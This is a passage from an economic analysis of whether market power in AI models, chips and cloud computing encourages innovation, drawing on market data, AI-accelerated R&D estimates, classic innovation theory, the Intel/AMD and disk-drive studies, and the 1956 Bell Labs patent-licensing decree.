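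Some followers have also found methods much cheaper than the trend would predict. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a better model, V3, that it had trained for just over $5 million. The general trend would have brought the cost down to about $16 million by then. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the method, but they argue that later firms can copy the method without repeating the research.

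They also think user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce input is good problems whose answers a computer can check, and engineers can create these without any customers. User data could become important again if models have to learn jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

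The industry's history supports Goldstein and Salib. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and a new design for language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, according to Korinek and Vipra. But all these newcomers needed enormous sums from investors, some of them large technology companies. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out links between layers of the supply chain, so they do not answer Narechania and Sitaraman's argument about those links.

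### What the measures show

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the price, quality and number of language models. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips and compares closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The table shows their figures alongside those for revenue and users.

| Measure | Recent figure | Source |
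|---|---|---|
| Revenue | OpenAI above $25 billion a year, Anthropic catching up (March 2026) | Goldstein and Salib |
| Usage | More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week (February 2026) | Goldstein and Salib |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Five companies own 71% (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |
| Developers offering the best quality at some price | 8, up from 2 three years earlier (April 2026) | OECD |
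| Lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones | About four months (January to May 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Price for a given quality | Down nearly 80% since January 2024 (April 2026) | OECD |

The user count makes the market look most concentrated, but it is a poor guide to revenue. It includes people who pay nothing, and it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Revenue gives more weight to heavy users, and the ranking by revenue has been changing quickly. Todd put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. At those rates, a company with a third of OpenAI's revenue would catch up in roughly a year.

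Revenue comparisons also depend on accounting. When another company sells access to its models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as its own revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20%. Under these rules, $10 billion in such sales would add $10 billion to Anthropic's revenue but only $2 billion to OpenAI's. Older figures therefore understate OpenAI's share of what customers spent.

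Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of AI computing power in early 2024. This figure is approximate because Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company has bought and converts them to a common unit based on maximum speed. It also leaves out how the owners use the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from these companies, so two of the strongest developers barely appear in the ownership figures. There is also plenty of computing power that the leading laboratories do not use, but Epoch AI expects them to take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for newcomers to rent.

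The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Many of them are probably small, so the eight that offer the best quality at one price or another are a better guide to concentration. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", but a developer typically stays in that leading group for only a few months.

Leads in quality have also been narrow. In the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used, people comparing answers from the top two models in November 2024 preferred OpenAI's over Google's about 55% of the time. The gap between closed and open-weight models is wider. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a customer that avoids them for security reasons has fewer cheap alternatives.

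Price is the measure that affects customers most directly. The OECD's price index adjusts for quality, so it shows roughly what it costs to buy the same performance, and that cost has halved about once a year. This does not prove that competition is strong, since a monopolist whose costs fell would also cut its price. Customers' bills have not necessarily fallen either, because the index uses the price per token, the small unit of text that developers charge for, and an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. If the price drops by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

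The figures show an oligopoly in which the leaders change often and rivals are close behind. They do not show that developers earn monopoly rents, and the losses in early 2026 make that unlikely for the specialist firms. The first premise of the argument from research is therefore much weaker for models than for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

### The chip layer

Nvidia has held a larger share of its market than any model developer is likely to have now. The figures vary widely because they count different things:

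- Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to the OECD.
- It received 83% of all revenue from AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to an estimate by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest in Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026).
- It supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).
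- It accounts for only 39% of the computing that leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy in future, on Cembalest's estimate.

These four figures measure different things, so they don't form a single downward trend. A count of graphics processors leaves out Google's own AI chips, which have a different design. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's share runs on its own chips. Nvidia's share of revenue may also exceed its share of computing power, because it charges a high margin that companies avoid paying when they design their own chips.

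The 39% is the best sign that Nvidia's position is weakening, though it covers only one group of customers and contracts can change. But in June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia as extending its dominance from training models to running them. In China, Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). American export restrictions caused much of that fall, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia would lose customers who were free to choose.

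Nvidia's customers also have unusual bargaining power. Epoch AI reports that four or five of them provide about half of its data-centre revenue. The largest can also design their own chips. This should eventually reduce Nvidia's rents, but a laboratory that switches to Google's chips will depend on one of its own competitors instead.

### Whether automated research lets the leaders pull away

Trailing developers have kept up partly because good ideas spread and the leaders' methods get cheaper. AI systems that do AI research could change this. Korinek and Vipra described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals. A small lead would then grow into a large one, unless further progress became difficult too quickly.

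METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far this had gone at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

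The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other developers do. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

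A leader can speed up without extending its lead. Suppose the leader and a follower both improve by one point a month, and the follower is four points, or four months, behind. If both double their speed, the gap stays at four points and the delay shrinks to two months. If only the leader doubles its speed, after a year the follower will be eight months behind, twice the original delay, but the performance gap will have quadrupled to 16 points. When progress is fast, even a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large commercial advantage for the leader.

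So far, public evidence suggests that the speed-up has spread. Open-weight models were only about four months behind in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's acceleration was already under way. But that comparison covers only released models. If the leaders use much stronger models internally, their advantage in research is larger than the public lag suggests.

How quickly the advantage spreads depends on what rivals can learn and buy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that other developers could use the same methods if they knew them. Rivals can also buy access to a leader's released models and use them in their own research,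 unless the leader restricts access or keeps its best models to itself.

Signs that the leading developers were pulling further ahead would include a growing gap on Epoch's index, fewer developers among the OECD's leaders, and a growing margin between what customers pay for the best models and what those models cost to run. If METR found a similar speed-up at developers further behind, that would support Goldstein and Salib. The most useful figure would be how long each developer uses a new model internally before releasing it, because this gives the developer a head start that rivals cannot buy.

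## Whether market power encourages innovation: theory and evidence

The second premise of the argument from research links rents to research. It can rest on the claim that large firms are better able to do research, or on the claim that firms with market power have more reason to do it. The two are easy to confuse because many firms are both large and powerful, but a big carmaker may face a dozen strong rivals, while a small drug company may be the only supplier of its medicine. The difference matters for antitrust law, which does not forbid firms from being large.

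### Size and market power

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the most conspicuous progress had come from large companies. Economists then tended to admire perfect competition, in which many small firms sell the same product and none can influence its price. Schumpeter thought a market that falls short of this ideal at every moment may still do better over decades if the hope of temporary market power drives firms to invent. He did not admire monopolies that had become secure.

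Access to finance is now the weakest reason to think large firms have an advantage in research. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, notes that modern capital markets, especially venture capital, make Schumpeter's point about finance much less important. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, raised enormous sums while losing money. Sales volume still matters, though. A cloud company that spends $50 billion a year running its data centres saves $500 million a year if it finds a way to cut that spending by 1%. A company a hundredth of the size saves $5 million a year from the same idea, so it cannot justify a $50 million project to look for it unless it expects to grow quickly or license the result.

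Patent records suggest that large firms invent a great deal. *Mega Firms Are More Crucial Than Ever for Innovation* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that the largest firms' share of novel patents fell from about 16% in the early 1980s to 8% in 2000, then fully recovered by 2016. This evidence concerns firm size and does not show that weak competition caused the inventions. Some of these firms probably became large because they were inventive.

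Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 set out a separate reason to want more research than companies choose to do. Much of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it, such as rivals who copy the result, scientists who build on it and customers who would have paid more. Economists call these benefits spillovers. Because a company counts only its own gain, it turns down some projects that would be worth their cost to society. The problem is worst in basic science, where nobody knows in advance which industry will use a discovery. Nelson thought that companies with many different products were more likely to find a use for an unexpected result, but a company can have many products without a monopoly in any of them.

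### Arrow's example

Arrow also compared what an invention is worth to firms in different markets. Suppose customers buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut that cost to 10.

In a competitive market, the price starts at 60 and no firm earns any rent. One firm then makes and patents the invention. With this demand, a monopolist's most profitable price is halfway between 100 and its unit cost, so the inventor charges 55. Its rivals cannot match that price because their cost is still 60. The inventor sells 45 units at a profit of 45 each, so it earns 2,025 more than it did before the invention.

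A firm that already has a secure monopoly charges 80 and sells 20 units at a profit of 20 each, or 400 in total. With the invention, it too would charge 55 and earn 2,025, but it would gain only 1,625 because the new profit replaces the 400 it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Society could gain more from the invention than either firm would. At the original competitive price of 60, customers buy 40 units, which are worth ½ × 40 × 40 = 800 more to them than they pay. If everyone could use the invention freely, the price would fall to 10, and customers would buy 90 units, worth ½ × 90 × 90 = 4,050 more to them than they pay.

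| Who gains | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor in a competitive market | 0 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Secure monopolist | 400 | 2,025 | 1,625 |
| Society, if everyone may use the invention | 800 | 4,050 | 3,250 |

If the research costs 1,800, the competitive firm does it and the monopolist does not. If it costs 2,500, neither firm does it, although society would be better off by 750. In this example, competition therefore reduces the underinvestment but does not remove it.

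The competitive firm's advantage depends on its patent. If imitators take more than about a fifth of the firm's 2,025, the invention is worth less to it than to the monopolist, who has no rivals to copy the invention. Arrow accepted this as the only reason to think that monopoly might give a better incentive to invent.

IBM's behaviour in the 1960s fits the replacement effect. Showalter and Edelson describe how IBM developed its System/360 computer while facing strong competition from Honeywell, Sperry Rand and General Electric. IBM's annual earnings more than doubled between 1964 and 1969, but the new computer made almost all of the company's existing machines obsolete. IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., then adopted a policy of never announcing a technology that would require more than 25% of the company's production.

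### A monopolist that fears entry

In Arrow's model, a monopolist that does nothing keeps its existing profit of 400. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist may lose that profit if somebody else makes the invention first.

Suppose a smaller invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 40, and either the monopolist or one new entrant will get the patent. If the monopolist gets it, it charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900. If the entrant gets it, it has to charge just under 60 to keep the monopolist out, so it sells about 40 units at a profit of about 20 each and earns about 800, while the monopolist earns nothing. The patent is worth more to the monopolist because a firm without competitors can charge a higher price, so the monopolist should be willing to spend more to get it.

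The monopolist's advantage disappears if the invention is large enough. With a cost of 10, the entrant could charge the full monopoly price of 55 without being undercut by the old firm, so the patent would be worth 2,025 to either firm.

Arrow's result applies to a monopolist that no rival threatens, while Gilbert and Newbery's applies to one that knows a rival will make the invention if it doesn't, and that can be fairly sure of winning by spending more. Research is seldom so predictable. When the timing of an invention is uncertain, the monopolist keeps earning its existing profit while it waits, which gives it less reason to hurry. It may also buy a patent to keep it from a rival and then leave it unused.

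Even where Gilbert and Newbery's result holds, it is a poor reason to protect a monopolist from rivals. The smaller invention is worth 900 to the monopolist only because a rival might enter. Without that threat, the invention would raise the monopolist's profit from 400 to 900, so it would be worth only 500.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model in which competition can either encourage or discourage research. Each industry has two firms, which improve their technology one step at a time. The firms may be level, or one may be a step ahead, and a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead.

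Suppose the leader earns 10 a year and the follower earns nothing. When the firms are level, each earns 4 if competition is weak and 1 if it is strong. A level firm that moves ahead gains 6 under weak competition and 9 under strong competition, so competition encourages it to innovate to escape low profits. A follower that catches up gains 4 under weak competition but only 1 under strong competition, so competition discourages it from innovating.

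The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little incentive to pull ahead, so they stay level for long periods and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition reduces innovation. Innovation plotted against competition therefore forms an inverted U.

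Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British manufacturing firms from 1973 onwards. They measured competition by the firms' price-cost margins and innovation by their US patents, and found an inverted U, with innovation first rising and then falling as competition increased. The paper became one of the most influential in the field, and Philippe Aghion and his co-author Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their work on innovation and growth.

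The inverted-U finding has not held up well. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, used the same data but allowed for a change in the early 1980s, when the United States created a specialised court for patent appeals. The inverted U disappeared. Innovation rose with competition between 1973 and 1982, but there was no relationship afterwards. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, was more favourable, finding that the inverted U survived reanalysis but was sensitive to the assumption that all industries follow the same curve. Both criticisms concern fitting one curve to very different markets or periods. An authority could not safely use such a curve to decide whether cloud computing has too much competition or too little.

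Shapiro objects instead that in much of this literature, "more competition" means that rivals copy an invention faster or more completely, which makes inventing less profitable. Antitrust authorities rarely cause such copying. They mostly block mergers and stop firms from excluding rivals. Shapiro quotes the economist Jonathan Baker's remark that "antitrust is not a general-purpose competition intensifier", meaning that authorities can choose cases where more competition is likely to help innovation.

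### Intel and AMD

Studying one industry closely avoids the problem of comparing unlike markets. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, examined PC processors between 1993 and 2004, when Intel and AMD made 95% of sales. Speed tests show directly how much these products improved, so they did not need to rely on patents. They estimated how much customers cared about price and quality and how efficiently each company turned research spending into better chips. They then simulated the market as if AMD had never existed, and again with the research that would be best for society.

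| Simulated market | Research spending per quarter | Improvements to the best chip per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.624 |
| Best for society | $6,672 million | 0.869 |

With Intel as a monopoly, chips improved 4.2% faster than with AMD in the market, but prices were 50% higher. Customers lost about $12 billion a year, or 4.2% of their total benefit. Intel's extra profit was slightly larger than that loss, so the total benefit to Intel and its customers was about 1% higher.

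The main reason for the faster innovation is that processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel had to compete with chips it had already sold. Without AMD, Intel could also have charged more for each upgrade, making improvements more profitable.

This is the best evidence here that market power can increase innovation. It contradicts the economist Massimo Motta's view, quoted in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker 2007), that the one robust conclusion is that monopoly is worse than competition for innovation. But the effect is small. Research spending doubled while progress sped up by only 4.2%, so a company's research budget can greatly overstate what the public gets from its rents. Removing AMD also closed less than a tenth of the gap between actual progress and what would have been best for society.

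Goettler and Gordon also estimated that innovation in the simulated monopoly raised customers' total benefit by 64% and Intel's profit by only 2.6%, compared with a world in which chips never improved. Such large spillovers to customers help explain why even a monopolist does far too little research.

Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle claims that it had shut AMD out of part of the market, for example by rewarding computer makers that used only Intel chips. Surprisingly, customers in the simulations did slightly better when AMD could not reach 40% of the market than when it could reach all of it, because faster innovation more than made up for higher prices. But the gain turned into a loss when AMD lost access to much more of the market, and no court could measure exclusion precisely enough to allow only the amount that helps customers.

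The main result can also reverse. If enough first-time customers arrived, an Intel monopoly would innovate less than the two competitors, because it would depend less on upgrades. Competition also produces more innovation in the model when customers care a lot about quality and little about price. AI has many first-time customers, and some will pay much more for the best system, so the Intel result is less likely to apply to AI. But Goettler and Gordon designed their model for products that people buy and keep, while AI customers mostly rent.

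### Disk drives

Intel faced the same rival throughout the study, but dozens of firms entered and left the hard disk drive industry as drives became smaller. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) uses data from 1981 to 1998 to examine why established manufacturers adopted new technology more slowly than newcomers, concentrating on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Across several such changes, only about half of the established firms ever made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

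In a 2013 draft, Igami estimated a model of the industry and then removed one influence at a time. To remove the replacement effect, the simulation split each established firm into one company that made old drives and another that could develop new ones without regard for the old business. The gap between the shares of newcomers and established firms that had adopted the new size fell from an average of 10.3 percentage points to 5.3. When the simulation instead removed the motive to get ahead of rivals, the gap grew to 16.5 points.

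Both Arrow's effect and Gilbert and Newbery's were therefore at work. The established firms could adopt the new technology more cheaply than newcomers, but the replacement effect still left them behind. In the published version, this effect explains at least 57% of the gap between the two groups. Because the established firms faced many competitors, the result also shows that even a firm without a monopoly can be reluctant to replace its own products.

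Igami's draft gives another estimate of spillovers. Up to 1998, customers gained about $128 billion in 1981 values, while manufacturers spent about $40 billion on innovation and recovered less than $30 billion from profits and selling assets when they left the industry. Igami put society's return, which includes both customers' and firms' gains, at 33.5% a year. The figures for firms leave out the survivors' later profits.

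The industry later consolidated from a dozen global manufacturers to three. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied the years from 1996 to 2016 and found a "plateau-shaped" relationship between competition and innovation, in which adding competitors helps at first and then makes little difference. They concluded that the usual practice of stopping mergers once three or fewer firms remain was roughly right. The plateau partly supports Jamison's favourable view of mergers in the industry, since a merger that reduces eight manufacturers to seven may do little harm to innovation. But the findings do not support his proposal to put the burden of proof on anyone who opposes a merger between the last few competitors.

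### Shapiro's three principles

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter's and Arrow's views are compatible. In Arrow's example, the inventor earns 2,025 whether or not it started as a monopolist, and the prospect of this profit is the reward Schumpeter had in mind. The monopolist has a weaker incentive to invent because it already earns 400. A policy can therefore let successful inventors profit and still stop established firms from blocking the next inventor.

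He proposes that authorities ask about three things:

- Contestability: can a firm win or protect profitable sales by offering something better?
- Appropriability: can it keep enough of the benefit to make the research worthwhile?
- Synergies: does combining different skills or technologies make a firm better at innovating?

High switching costs make the cloud market less contestable. Customers rarely change provider, so a provider that improves its service wins few of them from rivals. Providers can compete more easily for new spending, and there has been a lot of it. Even so, Amazon and Microsoft would probably have more reason to improve their services if customers could leave more easily. Measures that make switching easier could therefore encourage research even if they reduce rents.

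The lead changes often among developers of AI models, so contestability is high and appropriability may be the greater concern. A developer that can charge a high price for only a few months before others catch up may not recover the cost of an expensive new method. This is a stronger argument for tolerating concentration than the claim that monopolists are naturally inventive. But Shapiro would treat it as a problem of imitation, which patents and trade secrets address more directly than weak merger control does. Developers have also kept investing heavily despite rapid imitation, so the reward has evidently been large enough so far.

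Synergies are the best reason to allow some mergers. A company that designs chips and trains models may learn how to make them work better together. Shapiro would want evidence that the companies must merge to get these benefits, because they can often get similar ones from a contract.

Shapiro applies the principles to the merger of two drug companies, Genzyme and Novazyme, the only firms developing an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger, and its chairman relied partly on the lack of any general relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts that no simple relationship holds across industries, but he thinks the commission should have presumed that a merger between the only two research rivals was harmful, unless the firms could show a benefit that outweighed the harm.

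The economists Michael Katz and Howard Shelanski had suggested a more lenient rule, which would presume that a merger has no effect on innovation unless it creates a monopoly. Their paper *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets* also examines the wider argument that authorities should rely less on short-term signs of competition in high-tech industries. In AI, the two rules would differ most in practice for a merger between two of the three or four leading developers. The disk-drive findings support Shapiro's stricter rule when so few firms remain.

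### Market power in AI

There is still little direct evidence on AI. OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, and that firms with AI patents tend to increase their markups faster. Schumpeter would have expected successful inventors to gain market power, but the same pattern could arise if powerful firms patented more to protect their position. The findings therefore do not show whether innovation leads to market power or the reverse.

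*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country where businesses buy AI from a foreign monopolist, which can charge a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee raises the cost of everything businesses make with AI. The access fee makes it more expensive to start a business, so fewer new firms enter and customers have less choice. Both fees also send money abroad, which lowers national income.

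They express the effect on real income as the product of three ratios:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

0 means without AI and 1 means with it. W is real income, m is the cost of making one more unit in the industry that uses AI, and Y is national income before adjusting for prices in that industry. F is the ordinary fixed cost of running a firm there, and φ is the access fee. α is the industry's share of spending, and σ measures how easily customers substitute one firm's product for another's.

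Suppose half of all spending goes to this industry, σ is 3, and the access fee is half the ordinary fixed cost. The second ratio is then (2/3)^0.25, or about 0.90. Reduced choice alone would therefore lower real income by about 10%, even if AI made production cheaper. If a government capped only one fee, the monopolist could raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton favour competition or regulation that limits both. They add that open models and fast followers could also restrain prices.

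The model describes a monopolist, but several developers currently compete for business customers. It also fits a country that imports its AI better than it fits the United States, where much of the profit stays at home. Still, it shows a harm that the argument for tolerating concentration to fund research usually leaves out. High AI prices may pay for research at an AI developer while preventing new firms elsewhere from starting, including firms that would have invented something.

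Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that if monopoly rents are the main reward for developing frontier AI, restricting them too much "might dull incentives for innovation". Their model takes the technology as given, so it does not estimate how much research would be lost.

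## Bell Labs and the 1956 order to license its patents

Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, is the strongest historical case for the second premise, that rents pay for valuable research nobody would otherwise do. Its researchers produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory while AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. The case is also relevant to enforcement, because in 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit by letting other companies use its existing patents for free. Economists have since measured how those companies used the patents.

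### The monopoly that paid for the research

According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), AT&T owned or controlled 98% of American facilities for long-distance calls and 85% of those for local calls in 1956. AT&T and its subsidiaries were together known as the Bell System. The operating companies that ran the telephone service bought all their equipment from the system's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90% of the market for telecommunications equipment. Western Electric based its products on research from Bell Labs.

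The federal government had accepted AT&T's monopoly since 1913 because lawmakers thought only a single network could serve everyone, as History News Network's *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley* explains. In return, regulators limited the company's profits through rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set percentage on its capital. Suppose a telephone company has $10 billion of capital, a permitted return of 7% and costs of $3 billion a year. It may collect $3.7 billion a year from its customers. If it spends another $100 million on research and the regulator accepts this as a cost, it may collect $3.8 billion, and its shareholders still get their $700 million.

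AT&T's shareholders therefore had little to gain from cutting research, whereas an unregulated monopolist could keep the savings. Customers paid for Bell Labs through their telephone bills, and no competitor could undercut AT&T by doing without a laboratory. Market power did fund the research, but the money was closer to a tax on telephone calls than to the rents that Amazon earns from cloud computing.

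By 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people. About a third were scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of the US total, and four of them later won Nobel prizes in physics. Watzinger and colleagues credit the laboratory's scientists with radio astronomy (1932), the transistor (1947), cellular telephone technology (1947), information theory (1948), the solar cell (1954), the laser (1957) and the Unix operating system (1969).

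Much of this was basic science with no obvious connection to telephones. When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electrical communication, so its first head of research planned to cover everything from metallurgy to psychology and meteorology. AT&T was so large that it could probably apply a useful result somewhere in the business. The variety of skills also helped. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) notes that Purdue University and General Electric had also worked on solid-state electronics in the 1940s, but only Bell Labs had the necessary mix of physicists, chemists and metallurgists. The metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while Western Electric was making parts for wartime radar.

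Such broad research also left Bell with many patents it did not use. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using 4,225 of them. Some of the others were probably worthless or had nothing to do with telephones, so the count does not prove that Bell suppressed them. But the government later accused Bell of refusing to license patents that its rivals needed. These included the basic vacuum tube patents, without which telegraph companies could not compete with the telephone.

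### The lawsuit and the settlement

The Justice Department sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy its equipment through competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable royalties.

The Defense Department opposed a breakup. Bell Labs had worked on radar and about a thousand other projects during the Second World War, and it later ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, Bell got the case frozen in early 1952 because of the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Attorney General Herbert Brownell invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". Bell offered to license its patents. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote that the loss of Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital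 interests of our nation".

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court makes binding. It had two main terms:

- Bell had to license all its existing patents free of royalties to almost any applicant, and its later patents at reasonable rates.
- Bell had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

The first term covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of unexpired American patents. Bell kept Western Electric, and in 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left the equipment monopoly in place. Investors had apparently expected worse. AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, around the time Brownell and Bell's managers met to discuss a settlement.

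### What other companies did with the patents

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if it is free to use, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention.

Measuring the decree's effect on citations requires an estimate of how many Bell's patents would have received without it. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit to about 70,000 patents from other companies that had the same year, technical class and number of citations before 1949. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups about equally often. In 1955, when a settlement was expected, they began to cite Bell's patents more. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

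| Citations to Bell's patents, 1955–60 | Change due to the decree |
|---|---|
| By all other companies and inventors | +17% |
| By start-ups and individual inventors | +32% |
| By large or old companies | about +6% |
| By four companies that already had access | No effect |
| In patents for telephone equipment | No increase |

The 17% rise was large but started from a low base. Other companies cited a typical Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, compared with about 0.115 if there had been no decree. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, this comes to about 940 extra citations over six years. Watzinger and colleagues valued the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, assuming that nobody would have made any of them without the free patents.

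General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had agreements that let them use Bell's patents, and they did not cite them any more than before. If Bell's technology had happened to become more useful in 1955, these four companies should have built on it too.

Small companies probably gained most because they had found it hardest to get a licence. Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's price, with a discount for companies that offered their own patents in exchange, and start-ups had few to offer.

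The most important result for antitrust policy is that invention did not increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was meant to open. Manufacturers could now use Bell's designs for free, but this did little for them because they could not reach customers. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Almost all the extra invention took place in other industries, where more than half of Bell's patents had their main use and Bell did not control the customers.

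An earlier draft of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at only 7%. The published article, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reports the same pattern as the 2017 paper, a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. In a later study, three of the same economists repeated the published method without the transistor patents and again found a rise of about 17%. The direction of the effect and its absence in telephone equipment are therefore more certain than its exact size.

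The 2017 paper also found that total patenting grew about 25% more in technical fields where Bell had to license a patent than in similar fields where it did not. This is weaker evidence of the decree's effect, since the growth began in 1953, three years before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues link the early growth to the transistor, which Bell had by then begun to license widely.

### The transistor licences

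*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) studies these licences separately. In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended, including Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit. Over 30 companies then bought a licence, paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million of its pocket radios.

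Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% compared with matched patents. They rose no further when the decree abolished the royalties in 1956, so access and training seem to have mattered much more than price. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else was quite like the transistor, which makes any comparison doubtful, and that some of the later inventions might have come eventually anyway.

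Bell licensed the transistor voluntarily, but it did so while facing a lawsuit that threatened to break it up. Historians think Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the 1949 suit "one of the most important developments" for the commercial semiconductor industry and said it let the industry "really get started". He saw a direct connection between Bell's liberal licensing and the departure of researchers such as William Shockley, whose company in Palo Alto began the growth of Silicon Valley.

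The law professor Randy Picker is more doubtful. In a 2024 talk that ProMarket transcribed, Picker pointed out that Bell already had hundreds of patent licences with other companies, and that its military contracts obliged it to share the transistor. About 18 companies were making transistors by May 1955, before the decree. Some of Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the device. Antitrust was only one of several reasons for the transistor licences, so the 135% does not measure the effect of antitrust. The 17% is better evidence, because Bell had no comparable plan to give away the rest of its patents.

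Bell may also have been slow to release its own improvements. The first transistors used germanium, which works poorly at high temperatures. At a conference in May 1954, speakers were predicting that silicon transistors were still years away when Gordon Teal, who had left Bell for Texas Instruments, pulled several from his pocket. Picker says Bell Labs already had some silicon transistors but had not made them public. Bell's may not have been ready, but a newcomer, Texas Instruments, brought silicon transistors to market.

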